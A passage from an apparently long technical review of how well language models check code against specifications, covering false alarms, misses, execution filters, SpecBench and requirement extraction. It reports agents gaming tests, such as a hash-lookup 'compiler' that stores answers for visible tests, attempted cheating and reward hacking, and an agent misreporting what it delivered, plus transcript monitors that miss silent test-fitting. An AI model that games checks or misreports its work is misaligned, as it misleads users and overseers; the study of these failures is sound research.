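| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 3.6 → 0.4 → 1.9 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 |
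| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 5.3 → 7.1 → 4.3 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 |

Even with the plain prompt, every reviewer rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. With the longest prompt, every reviewer missed fewer faulty programs but rejected more correct ones. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and made Mistral more lenient.

Longer prompts usually led the models to wrongly reject more additional correct programs than the additional faulty ones they caught. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty MBPP programs and rejected 184 correct ones. Asking for an explanation cut the 19 to 0 but raised the wrong rejections to about 380, and asking for a fix as well raised them to 451. The paper's discussion attributes the 451 to the explanation prompt, but the figure matches the rate for the longest prompt, which asks for both. With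 that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught three more faulty HumanEval programs than with the plain one, but rejected 16 more correct ones.

In both longer prompts, the verdict comes before the explanation. GPT-4o writes its answer from left to right with no hidden reasoning stage, so a flawed explanation can't have led it to the wrong verdict. The longer prompts themselves must have made it more likely to reject code. Jin and Chen suggest that such prompts may imply stricter criteria than the requirement contains.

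The direction of the effect is more dependable than any single figure. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper, used the same three kinds of prompt on correct programs only. GPT-4o's false-alarm rates on HumanEval were 48%, 78% and 89% in that paper, compared with 26%, 59% and 73% in the later one. Results also vary within the later paper, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate on HumanEval with the longest prompt is 36% in one experiment and 46% in another.

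*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an even sharper trade-off between rejecting wrong programs and accepting correct ones, using contest problems from LiveCodeBench. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted no wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With a balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs but also 92% of the wrong ones. Neither prompt made the model a useful reviewer, because it could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones.

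The same work combined three other small models and accepted a program only if all three accepted it. Individually, the models accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs. All three accepted the same wrong program in 16% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent.

### The reasons reviewers give

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections into 12 categories. Four of these account for 87%:

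| Reason given | Share | What the reviewer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The program breaks a rule that the requirement doesn't contain |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The program goes wrong at the edge of a range, when it doesn't |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The program breaks a rule that the reviewer has misunderstood |

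Complaints about style and speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore them would remove few false alarms.

A correct version of the February function shows how an invented requirement arises:

```python
def february_days(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 29
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

Suppose a reviewer rejects this function because `february_days(-5)` returns 28 instead of raising an error. The reviewer has described the program's behaviour correctly, and many programmers would add the check. But none of the specification's three requirements mentions negative years. The reviewer has found a gap in the specification and reported it as a fault in the program. A useful reviewer would pass the program and ask what the function should do with a negative year.

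The complaint that "the leap-year logic is incomplete" doesn't give a developer an input to test. If the reviewer had claimed that the function returns 28 for the year 2000, a developer could have checked by running it once. Jin and Chen propose that reviewers cite the clause a program violates and give an input that shows the violation. The invented requirement would fail the first condition, and the leap-year complaint would fail the second.

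A reviewer can also correctly reject a program but explain the fault wrongly. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the reviewers' explanations for correctly rejected programs with the known faults. The explanations matched the symptom more than 90% of the time, but the type of fault only 38 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Symptoms are easy to match because there are only a few kinds, and "incorrect output" fits most faulty programs. The fault types are debatable. For example, a loop that should count every digit of a number stops when the number reaches 12. This fault is labeled a wrong value in the benchmark, but the reviewer called it missing logic.

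Some explanations contradicted their own verdicts. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions as a reviewer, 93% were rejections with explanations that supported the program. Gemini mostly did the reverse, answering yes and then describing a defect. Anyone who records only the verdicts would miss these warning signs.

Acting on a false alarm can damage working code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's first drafts passed the tests on 91.4% of tasks. After review by GPT-5.5 and revision, 82.8% passed, a net loss of ten tasks. Review helped when the roles were reversed, with the pass rate for GPT-5.5's drafts rising from 71.6% to 89.7% after Claude reviewed them.

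### Attempts to reduce the false alarms

In their 2025 paper, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that don't ask for a fix. In one, the reviewer lists the obligations in the requirement and then marks each as satisfied or not. In the other, it describes what the program should do and, separately, what the code does, then compares the two. The second prompt cut GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 48% to 15%. Across three models, three benchmarks and two prompts, false alarms fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. But the experiment had no faulty programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have had a perfect score, and the new prompts may simply have made the reviewers more lenient.

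Splitting a verdict into smaller questions can also make it less accurate. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, gave small Qwen3 models a correct program and a subtly faulty one and asked which was correct. Asked directly, the models chose correctly 94% of the time on easy problems and 45% on hard ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then used a published method in which one copy of the model turns an opinion of each program into a list of claims and another copy checks them. Accuracy over all problems fell from 73% to 21%, mainly because the method declared most pairs equally good. The checker accepted 81% of the claims it received. Itemising a review therefore helps only if the model checking the items can recognise false ones.

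Jin and Chen's 2026 remedy uses execution. When a reviewer rejects a program and offers a fix, a filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four outcomes:

- If both pass and give the same outputs on the extra tests, the fix was unnecessary and the filter approves the original.
- If only the original passes, the fix has broken a working program and the filter approves the original.
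- If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

One reviewer rejected `february_days` because it did not raise an error for negative years. The reviewer's fix would add one line and leave the function's behavior unchanged for every ordinary year, so the filter would overturn the rejection if the extra tests used only ordinary years.

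| Average of five reviewers, longest prompt | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The gain is large, but the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which an auditor would lack. These benchmarks count a program as correct largely because it passes those tests, so running them without any reviewer would presumably have cleared every correct program, including the 29% on MBPP that the filter still rejected. Jin and Chen don't report how the filter performs with only the generated tests, which is how an auditor without a trusted test suite would have to use it.

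The filter is also risky for programs written to special-case particular tests. Such a program passes those tests, so only the generated tests can support the reviewer's objection. If none of them triggers the fault, the filter will overturn a correct rejection.

### Vague requirements, planted faults and old models

Some of the false alarms may come from ambiguous requirements in the benchmark. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may follow one of several reasonable readings of its requirement, so a reviewer that applies another reading is marked wrong. With the plain prompt, all five reviewers had their highest false-alarm rate on MBPP, which has the shortest descriptions. This is consistent with vagueness causing many of the disagreements. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the same reviewers rejected many more of the same programs when they were asked for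 a fix.

The low miss rates should be read just as cautiously. Most of the faults were planted in short functions, and the faults make the programs fail ordinary tests. A reviewer that rejects most programs will also reject most faulty ones, even without noticing the faults. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected virtually every faulty MBPP program but also 88% of the correct ones, so its rejections were little evidence that a program was faulty.

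The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the paired experiment with 2026 models. The closest study is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 repairs to Django that coding agents had written. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

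Fifty-five of the repairs were wrong and 35 were correct. Most of the wrong ones had passed the original SWE-bench tests but failed a stronger set.

| Reviewer | Misses at low effort | Misses at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected correct repairs in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. They missed many faults but raised few false alarms, the reverse of Jin and Chen's result. Better models may explain some of the drop in false alarms, but the study design also changed. Shen and colleagues chose faults that had already escaped one set of tests, which makes them harder to find than planted ones. They also told the reviewer to reject a repair only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

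Vague requirements affect this study as well. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a reviewer that accepts the repair may be right. Shen and colleagues had already reclassified seven repairs from wrong to correct because the test checked a detail, such as the name of a helper function, that the report did not specify. Without the 32 doubtful cases, the data no longer show that high effort reduces misses for any of the three models.

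### Tests written from the specification

A reviewer can also write tests, run them and reject the program if any fails. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) report in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* that false alarms fell from 33% to 0% when the model writing the tests had the specification. This does not show that the method solves the problem Jin and Chen found, because the two studies made different comparisons.

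Haeri and Ghelichi described each programming task in a *ticket*, a short request that leaves out some edge cases, and in a specification, which lists the intended behaviour as about five rules. Claude models wrote programs from the tickets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests without seeing the programs. Sonnet worked either from the ticket alone, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, or from the ticket and the rules, writing one test for each rule. The reference labels came from a separate set of hand-written tests.

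The 33% comes from three functions and is due entirely to one requirement that the model added. The model wrote 36 test cases for these functions from the tickets, and three had wrong expected answers. All three were for a function that turns a number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. They came from independent attempts, and each expected the input 0 to raise an error. The ticket mentions only positive integers, and the reference program returns an empty string for 0.

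Jin and Chen's reviewers had the full requirement, though it lacked detail. Haeri and Ghelichi measured the effect of giving a tester a more complete one, and their result supports the view that missing detail causes false alarms. It doesn't show that running tests is more accurate than reading code, because both conditions involved running tests.

A later experiment in the same paper varied the model that wrote the tests. It used 30 faulty programs and 18 correct ones.

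| Model writing the tests | Misses, ticket only | Misses, with rules | False alarms, ticket only | False alarms, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 7% | 89% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rules never made a model worse, and for GPT-5.5 they removed both kinds of error. But the 18 correct programs are six versions of each of only three functions, so one recurring mistake could account for many of the false alarms. The ticket-only results are also unstable. Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the 30 faulty programs here, but it missed 12 of the same 30 in the main experiment, where Haeri and Ghelichi accessed it through a different service.

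The evidence is stronger where the reference is code other people wrote. Haeri and Ghelichi had models reimplement eight functions from Python's standard library and used the original functions to judge the results. Tests written from the ticket rejected correct programs in 68% of checks, while tests written from the library's documented behaviour rejected none.

The advantage disappeared on HumanEval, a public benchmark. Three Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, wrote programs and tests for 24 of its problems. The tests wrongly rejected 38 of 202 correct programs (19%), both with and without a list of rules, so the 0% in the paper's abstract doesn't carry over to this benchmark. This is the closest available comparison with Jin and Chen's experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs, although the programs and the method of review differ.

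The rules also have to come from somebody who knows the intended behaviour. When Sonnet 4.6 derived them from the tickets, its tests caught 47% of the faulty programs and rejected no correct ones. After Haeri and Ghelichi told it to focus on errors and boundaries, the tests caught all the faulty programs but also rejected 33% of the correct ones. Jin and Chen found the same trade-off, but here it came from changing the prompt for writing rules. Deleting the rules about invalid input from the human-written lists cut the number of faulty programs caught from 30 to 6.

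Even a correct rule can lead to a weak test. One function had to reject any chunk size below 1. The model tested 0, which raised an error as required, and missed that the program failed to reject −1.

Tests can also go wrong if the tester reads the program first. When Haeri and Ghelichi showed the tester 24 faulty programs, its ticket-only tests caught none, down from seven, because it treated the programs' behaviour as intended. Tests based on the rules still caught all 24. An auditor who wants independent tests should therefore have the model write them from the specification before it sees the code.

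Stronger models still write checks that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. Of the 222 tasks, 47 are code repairs, and others include operating a simulated bank. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had the best overall score, but its checks accepted only 67% of the valid solutions while rejecting 95% of the invalid ones. All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, and on the code repairs their checks accepted an average of 40% of the valid solutions.

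In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Some of GPT-5.5's checks required a repair at a particular place in the code and rejected valid repairs made elsewhere. The models had tested their checks, but often on solutions that shared the same mistaken assumption, or without confirming that a valid solution passed.

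Yin and colleagues recommend running each check on a correct solution and on other solutions the task permits. An auditor with a single program of unknown quality usually has no such solutions. If a generated test fails, someone has to read the test and find the requirement it enforces before counting the failure against the program.

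## Large programs built from long specifications and checked by hidden tests

Most of the experiments so far used single functions, contest solutions or repairs to existing projects, but an auditor may receive a whole system with hundreds of requirements. The tasks in SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, are closer to that. SpecBench scores the agents that write the programs rather than reviewers, so it provides no miss rate or false-alarm rate. But it does show which faults a reviewer would have to find in large programs that pass their tests.

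In each of the 30 tasks, an agent receives a written specification and a suite of visible tests and must write a complete program. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to add no new requirements. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several models.

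In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce an existing program's output exactly, Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent. It does this because an agent that could see all the tests might store the answers in a table instead of writing the program, as one of SpecBench's agents did.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Codex's task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and recorded what each one printed. It then special-cased these programs on a large scale, delivering a "compiler" built around a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" computes a *hash*, or short fingerprint, of a C program's text, finds the matching entry in the table and produces instructions that print the stored output.

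Zhao and colleagues measure such failures by the gap

$$G = V - H$$

where $V$ is the percentage of visible tests that a program passes and $H$ is the percentage of held-out tests that it passes. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, so its gap is 97 points. In another task, an agent wrote a database for SQL, the standard query language, that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

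| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Unfinished compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

For an audit, the held-out pass rate matters more than the gap, because a bad program can have a small gap. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, and the unfinished compiler fails more than half of the held-out tests but has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler.

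Codex wrote the unfinished compiler, a genuine attempt of 7,900 lines, before it wrote the lookup table. AIDE, the search program that directed Codex, ranked the versions by their results on the visible tests and kept the table. Any development process that selects code by visible test results can discard a genuine implementation in favour of one that special-cases the tests.

The size of a gap also depends on how it is measured. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) takes a set of programs and subtracts the share that pass every hidden test from the share that pass every visible test. The SQL database would count in full toward that gap, but the lookup table would add nothing because it failed 3% of the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues' measure includes both programs, but it can be coarse. Their paper lists only 11 held-out tests for the SQL task, so one test moves the gap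 by 9 percentage points.

### Program size and extra tests

Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of results exceed, rises by 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The abstract gives 28 points and doesn't mention that the figure describes the worst results. Between the smallest and the largest task, the rise comes to

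$$27 \times \log_{10}\frac{110{,}000}{1{,}500} \approx 50 \text{ points}$$

Program length accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it can't reliably predict the gap for a particular program.

The tasks also differ in how many visible tests they have relative to their size. The operating-system kernel has 36, about one per 3,000 lines, while the JSON parser has 45, about one per 33 lines. The agents building the largest programs therefore had far less feedback on each part, which may explain some of the trend.

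Thin testing doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since adding visible tests didn't consistently close it. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, then others about as difficult as the held-out tests. The SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three held-out tests. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent can build a combination of features but hasn't been told it matters, and may do harm when the combination is hard to build.

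More tests of the same kind can also leave a whole class of requirements unchecked. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench. It passes all of GCC's "torture tests", more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers. On SpecBench it compiled over 97% of the valid programs that combine features correctly, but it also accepted programs that a C compiler should reject. One of them made the same mistake as this example, which gives two numbers to a function that takes one:

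```c
int half(int n) { return n / 2; }
int main(void) { return half(8, 3); }
```

SpecBench's 299 held-out compiler tests include 61 invalid programs of this sort. Claude's C Compiler failed about 50 of the 299 tests. If its failure rate on all valid programs matched its rate on the combined ones, about 7 of those failures were on valid code, and the other 43 or so were invalid programs that it accepted. The torture tests couldn't have revealed this, because they check only that valid programs produce the right output.

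A reviewer with the specification has a better chance here than someone writing such a suite. The specification states the rule about the number of arguments, so a reviewer can look for the code that enforces it and report that it is missing. Haeri and Ghelichi's small experiment also showed the importance of such rules, since their tests caught far fewer faults once they deleted the rules about invalid input.

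### Faults that no single file shows

Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, programs that mishandle unusual cases, and programs whose features work separately but not together. Deliberate exploits were rare. Programs whose features didn't work together were much more common, especially among weaker models, which scored close to stronger ones on the visible tests.

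A reviewer should find the lookup table easy to reject. A C compiler needs code that reads the language's grammar, and this one has thousands of lines of stored answers instead. The SQL database is harder. Consider a query of the kind that it failed:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
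```

The query lists departments with more than five employees. `JOIN` matches each employee with a department, `GROUP BY` collects the rows for each department, and `HAVING` drops those with five or fewer. The agent had implemented each clause separately, and each implementation passed its visible tests. But the code for `GROUP BY` didn't account for columns that `JOIN` added from the second table, so it couldn't find `departments.name`.

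The `GROUP BY` code and the `JOIN` code each look reasonable when read alone. The fault is that the program has no shared record of which columns exist at each stage, and a reader notices this only by following a query through the whole program. A reviewer that gives one verdict per requirement could mark every command's requirement as met and approve a database that fails most realistic queries.

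Adding every combination of features to the list of requirements soon becomes impractical. A specification with 40 features has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A reviewer could probably work more efficiently by asking where the program keeps information that several features need, and whether all of those features use it. In the SQL database, that question would lead directly to the fault. No experiment has measured whether reviewers do better when told to ask it.

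#### Library code that nothing uses

Tests can also miss a fault in how a program's parts are connected when the program behaves correctly. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers can use in their own applications. The specification was a working version of the table in React, a web framework, and the agent had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular.

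A suite of 222 tests checked the table in a browser, using a small demo application because a library does not run on its own. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not the test code. Its program passed at least 221 tests in 11 of those runs. In the other run, the agent never used the tests, and its program passed 161.

In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo did work that belonged in the library, such as sorting rows or resizing columns. Sometimes the library contained the right code but the demo never called it, and sometimes the library lacked the code. One agent reported that it had delivered standalone components for the table, but it had written a single 1,758-line file with no library.

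Ma and colleagues replaced library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests to confirm which code was unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the demo relied on the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. A reviewer that can run code could use this method on any component whose role is in doubt.

The case exposes a weakness in using hidden tests to produce reference labels. A program without the required library would be labeled compliant. If a reviewer correctly rejected the program for that omission, the results would count the rejection as a false alarm.

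### Incomplete work and gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but it also counts honest but incomplete work. An agent that tries to connect `JOIN` with `GROUP BY` and fails gets the same score as one that doesn't try because no visible test requires it.

The six runs in which Ma and colleagues gave the agent no access to the tests support the objection. The agent built real libraries, but each failed 33 to 74 of the 222 tests. The agent had checked them with its own tests, which didn't cover interactive behaviour, and the researchers call the missing behaviour "honest gaps". *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, also distinguishes "reward hacking", in which an agent actively exploits a weakness, from an ordinary testing error, in which a wrong program passes because the tests are incomplete.

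Evidence from other large programs suggests that incomplete work is more common than cheating. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed attempts at building large pieces of software. In 42% the code didn't work, in 31% the agent ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat. These are a model's labels, but the method was strict about cheating, since any sign of it overrode the other categories.

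A failed hidden test isn't always the fault of the code's author. Some of the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro had hidden tests for requirements that the description omitted and a developer couldn't reasonably have inferred. Zhao and colleagues say their tests add no requirements, but whether a test adds one is debatable when a long specification describes features one at a time and leaves readers to work out how they interact.

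The objection to the name is right, and it makes SpecBench poor evidence of how often agents cheat. It matters less to an auditor, because a database that can't run ordinary queries fails its specification whatever the agent intended. But it does affect what reviewers should be asked, because a reviewer asked whether the agent cheated could truthfully answer no for the SQL database. Detection rates for gamed tests are therefore a poor guide to how many such faults reviewers would catch.

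### Reviewers on comparable programs

No published study appears to have measured reviewers' errors on SpecBench's programs. The closest is a June 2026 study by Desai and colleagues. Its 20 tasks include a C compiler, a payment service and a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. The reference program for the Kubernetes task has about 216,000 lines. Thirteen combinations of agent and model made 1,300 attempts. A language model then read each transcript along with the test results and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

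The reviewer found at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of the attempts. In 10.2% (132 attempts), it flagged the submitted program as containing a deliberate way around the checks. None of these attempts counted as a success. But Desai and colleagues did not measure the reviewer's miss rate, and they warn that the reviewer can't catch an agent that silently fits its program to the visible tests. An exploit that escaped both the reviewer and the hidden checks would count as an honest success, so the finding that no exploit succeeded covers only detected exploits.

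Some of the tasks also use a reviewer that operates the finished application in a browser. In one attempt at a clone of Slack, a workplace chat service, the program passed the tests of its server and message protocols, but the browser reviewer found that users couldn't get past the registration window. Failures like this, in how parts work together, are hard to see in the code, though one example isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

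The Qwen Team built an agent that inspects a whole codebase in several rounds and compares it with the specification. The team used the agent's judgements to select programs for training a model, and training on them gave better results than training on a random sample of the same size. So the judgements must contain some useful information, but an audit requires more than that. The team describes checking such large programs faithfully as an open problem.

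In an earlier version of their study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. The agents were optimising existing code, and "hacking" meant improving the public measure but not the private one. On tasks that speed up code for graphics processors, a review after each improvement reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on ten algorithm problems the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. They didn't record how accurate the reviews were, but the results give little reason to trust an agent's review of its own work.

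In October 2026, Sion and April tested a more independent form of review. They planted 46 faults in three services where the result of one request can depend on earlier ones. A model that had not seen the author's conversation or tests then wrote new tests from the specification, and these caught more of the faults than the author's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Using a model from another company didn't improve the results further, so not having seen the author's work seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. The new tests occasionally expected wrong answers, and they exposed ambiguities in the specification. Because the researchers chose the faults and planted them in correct programs, the experiment doesn't show how well this method would find the faults that agents leave in large programs.

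## Reviews against long specifications scored by experts or known defects

Measuring how often a reviewer finds the faults in programs like SpecBench's requires a long document and a program that departs from it in known places. Several groups have come close to this setup, using internet standards, the rules of a blockchain network and scientific papers. Some of them counted only the defects their reviewer reported, which can show the reviewer's precision but not its miss rate, because nobody knows how many defects it overlooked.

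### The steps of an audit

Internet standards appear in documents called RFCs, short for Requests for Comments. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*, describe RFCScan, a system that checks network software against them. One 49-page RFC defines BFD, a protocol that routers use to detect quickly when the connection between them fails. The program that implements it has 17,300 lines. Among much else, the RFC requires a router to record the reason when an administrator shuts a session down. In simplified form, the program did this:

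```c
void shut_down(struct session *s) {
    s->state = ADMIN_DOWN;
    /* missing: s->reason = ADMIN_DOWN; */
}
```

The router at the other end may then mistake a planned shutdown for a fault. A reviewer needs four steps to get from the 49 pages to this missing line:

1. Split the document into requirements. RFCScan cuts the RFC at its section headings. Other systems extract single rules, such as "when an administrator shuts a session down, record that as the reason".
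2. Find the relevant code. RFCScan has a model summarise every function, file and directory in advance. It then works down from the directories whose summaries fit the requirement to the likely functions.
3. Judge the requirement, ideally quoting both the sentence in the document and the lines of code. RFCScan's model can answer yes, no or "unknown". After an "unknown" it fetches related functions and tries again.
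4. Combine the verdicts. RFCScan takes a second look at each alarm to remove mistaken ones, and people then merge alarms that describe the same fault.

A violation has to survive every step. Suppose a reviewer extracts 95% of the violated requirements, finds the right code for 90% of those, and judges 85% of the remaining cases correctly. Of 40 violations, it extracts 38, finds the code for about 34 and reports about 29:

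$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.73$$

The miss rate is 27%, although no single step fails more than 15% of the time. The last step can raise the miss rate by discarding correct alarms.

The multiplication is exact if each rate covers only the cases that survived the previous step. If the three rates come from separate experiments, it also assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. If every violation lost at the first or second step would also have been lost at the third, the reviewer loses only 15% in total. If no violation would be lost at more than one step, it loses 30%. So with these three rates, the reviewer could find anywhere from 70% to 85% of the violations.

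### Turning the document into requirements

Real specifications contain statements that nobody can check or that contradict themselves. In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract rules from cybersecurity requirements at the carmaker NIO. The model reported problems in 75 of 222 items. One item required passwords to contain uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but its example pattern broke this rule. The contradiction had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

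Another item required a car's WiFi hotspot to switch off when the system was "not in use", without defining the phrase. The code switched it off after certain local signs of inactivity, and the reviewer reported a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the requirement rather than the code. If an extraction step had chosen one meaning of "not in use" without flagging the choice, it would have given the later steps a precise rule that nobody wrote. This resembles the invented requirements that cause reviewers to falsely reject short functions. Their system therefore lists ambiguous requirements separately for people to resolve.

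Extraction can also leave rules out. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, repeated runs on the same text produced different sets of rules, so Zhou and colleagues merged the results of up to three runs. They checked the rules extracted for the WiFi system by hand and found none that were wrong. They did not check how many were missing, because that would have required going through the whole text again.

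*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) provides evidence of how missing requirements can weaken an audit. The paper's system, SPECA, audits software for Ethereum, a blockchain network in which independently written programs must all follow the same specification. Claude Opus derived requirements from the specification once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked every program against them. The reference labels came from a public contest on ten programs, in which the judges accepted 15 faults from 366 submissions.

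Using only the requirements it derived automatically, SPECA found 8 of the 15 faults, a miss rate of 47%. With so few faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%. When Kamba and colleagues added seven requirements by hand, SPECA found all 15. All the misses of known faults therefore came from the first step, deriving the requirements, so the even spread of losses in the illustration above may be unrealistic.

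Kamba and colleagues ran this experiment after the contest had ended, so they may have known which faults the extra requirements had to catch. The perfect score shows that the checking worked when the list of requirements was right, but not that an expert would have written the right list in advance.

Most of the seven missing requirements concerned either mathematical special cases or changes to the protocol's rules over time. One such special case is a value that passes the usual validity check but that the cryptography does not allow. A reader can work out the rule changes only by comparing several documents. An auditor could focus expert time on requirements like these instead of repeating the whole extraction.

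SPECA also found four faults that weren't among the accepted contest findings and that developers confirmed by fixing them. One was in a cryptographic library that several Ethereum programs share, where a function was supposed to compute a check from a list with duplicates removed but used the original list. The code therefore had more faults than the contest's 15, and the miss rates apply only to those 15.

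#### Several requirements that lead to one fault

In 11 of the 15 cases, two or more requirements led SPECA to the same fault. This overlap makes an audit more robust than the simple multiplication suggests. If a reviewer finds a violation through one requirement 73% of the time, and a second requirement offers an independent route to it, the chance of finding it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.73)^2 \approx 0.93$$

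Full independence is unlikely, because the same model reads the same code both times. The benefit also disappears when the document states a rule only once.

#### False alarms from a bad list

SPECA first raised 102 alarms. A review step removed 30, and a third of the 72 that reached a person (24) were false. The false-alarm rate, the share of checks on compliant code that raised an alarm, looks much lower. The audit produced 647 outputs, apparently one for each check of a requirement against a program, and 58 of them were real findings. At most 589 checks were therefore of compliant code, so the 24 false alarms give a rate of at least 4%. The rate may be somewhat higher, since some of the 589 may have been missed faults or outside the audit's scope.

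Kamba and colleagues traced ten of 16 false alarms to badly derived requirements and the other six to misreadings of the code. In eight of the ten, SPECA had treated a trusted connection between two components as open to attackers, and in the other two it had misread the specification.

Kamba and colleagues conclude that the quality of the requirements limits such audits more than the model's reasoning does. A comparison on a separate set of C and C++ projects supports this. Sonnet 4.5 raised 6 false alarms and the older Sonnet 4 raised 13, but Sonnet 4.5 also reported fewer faults beyond those already known, 12 against 18. They think the newer model kept more strictly to the requirements, while the older one went beyond them into neighbouring code and sometimes found faults there. For most of these extra faults, the evidence that they are real is the researchers' own judgement.

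### Finding the relevant code

Software engineers call the second step, linking each requirement to the files that implement it, *requirement tracing*. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested it on three Java projects, each with 57 to 131 requirements and 116 to 226 files. Each project comes with a list of correct links, which they used as the reference labels.

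The usual method compares the wording of a requirement with each file and gives a model only the 20 most similar files to read. Banerjee and colleagues compared this search with giving GPT-5 the whole project and telling it to prefer wrong links to missed ones.

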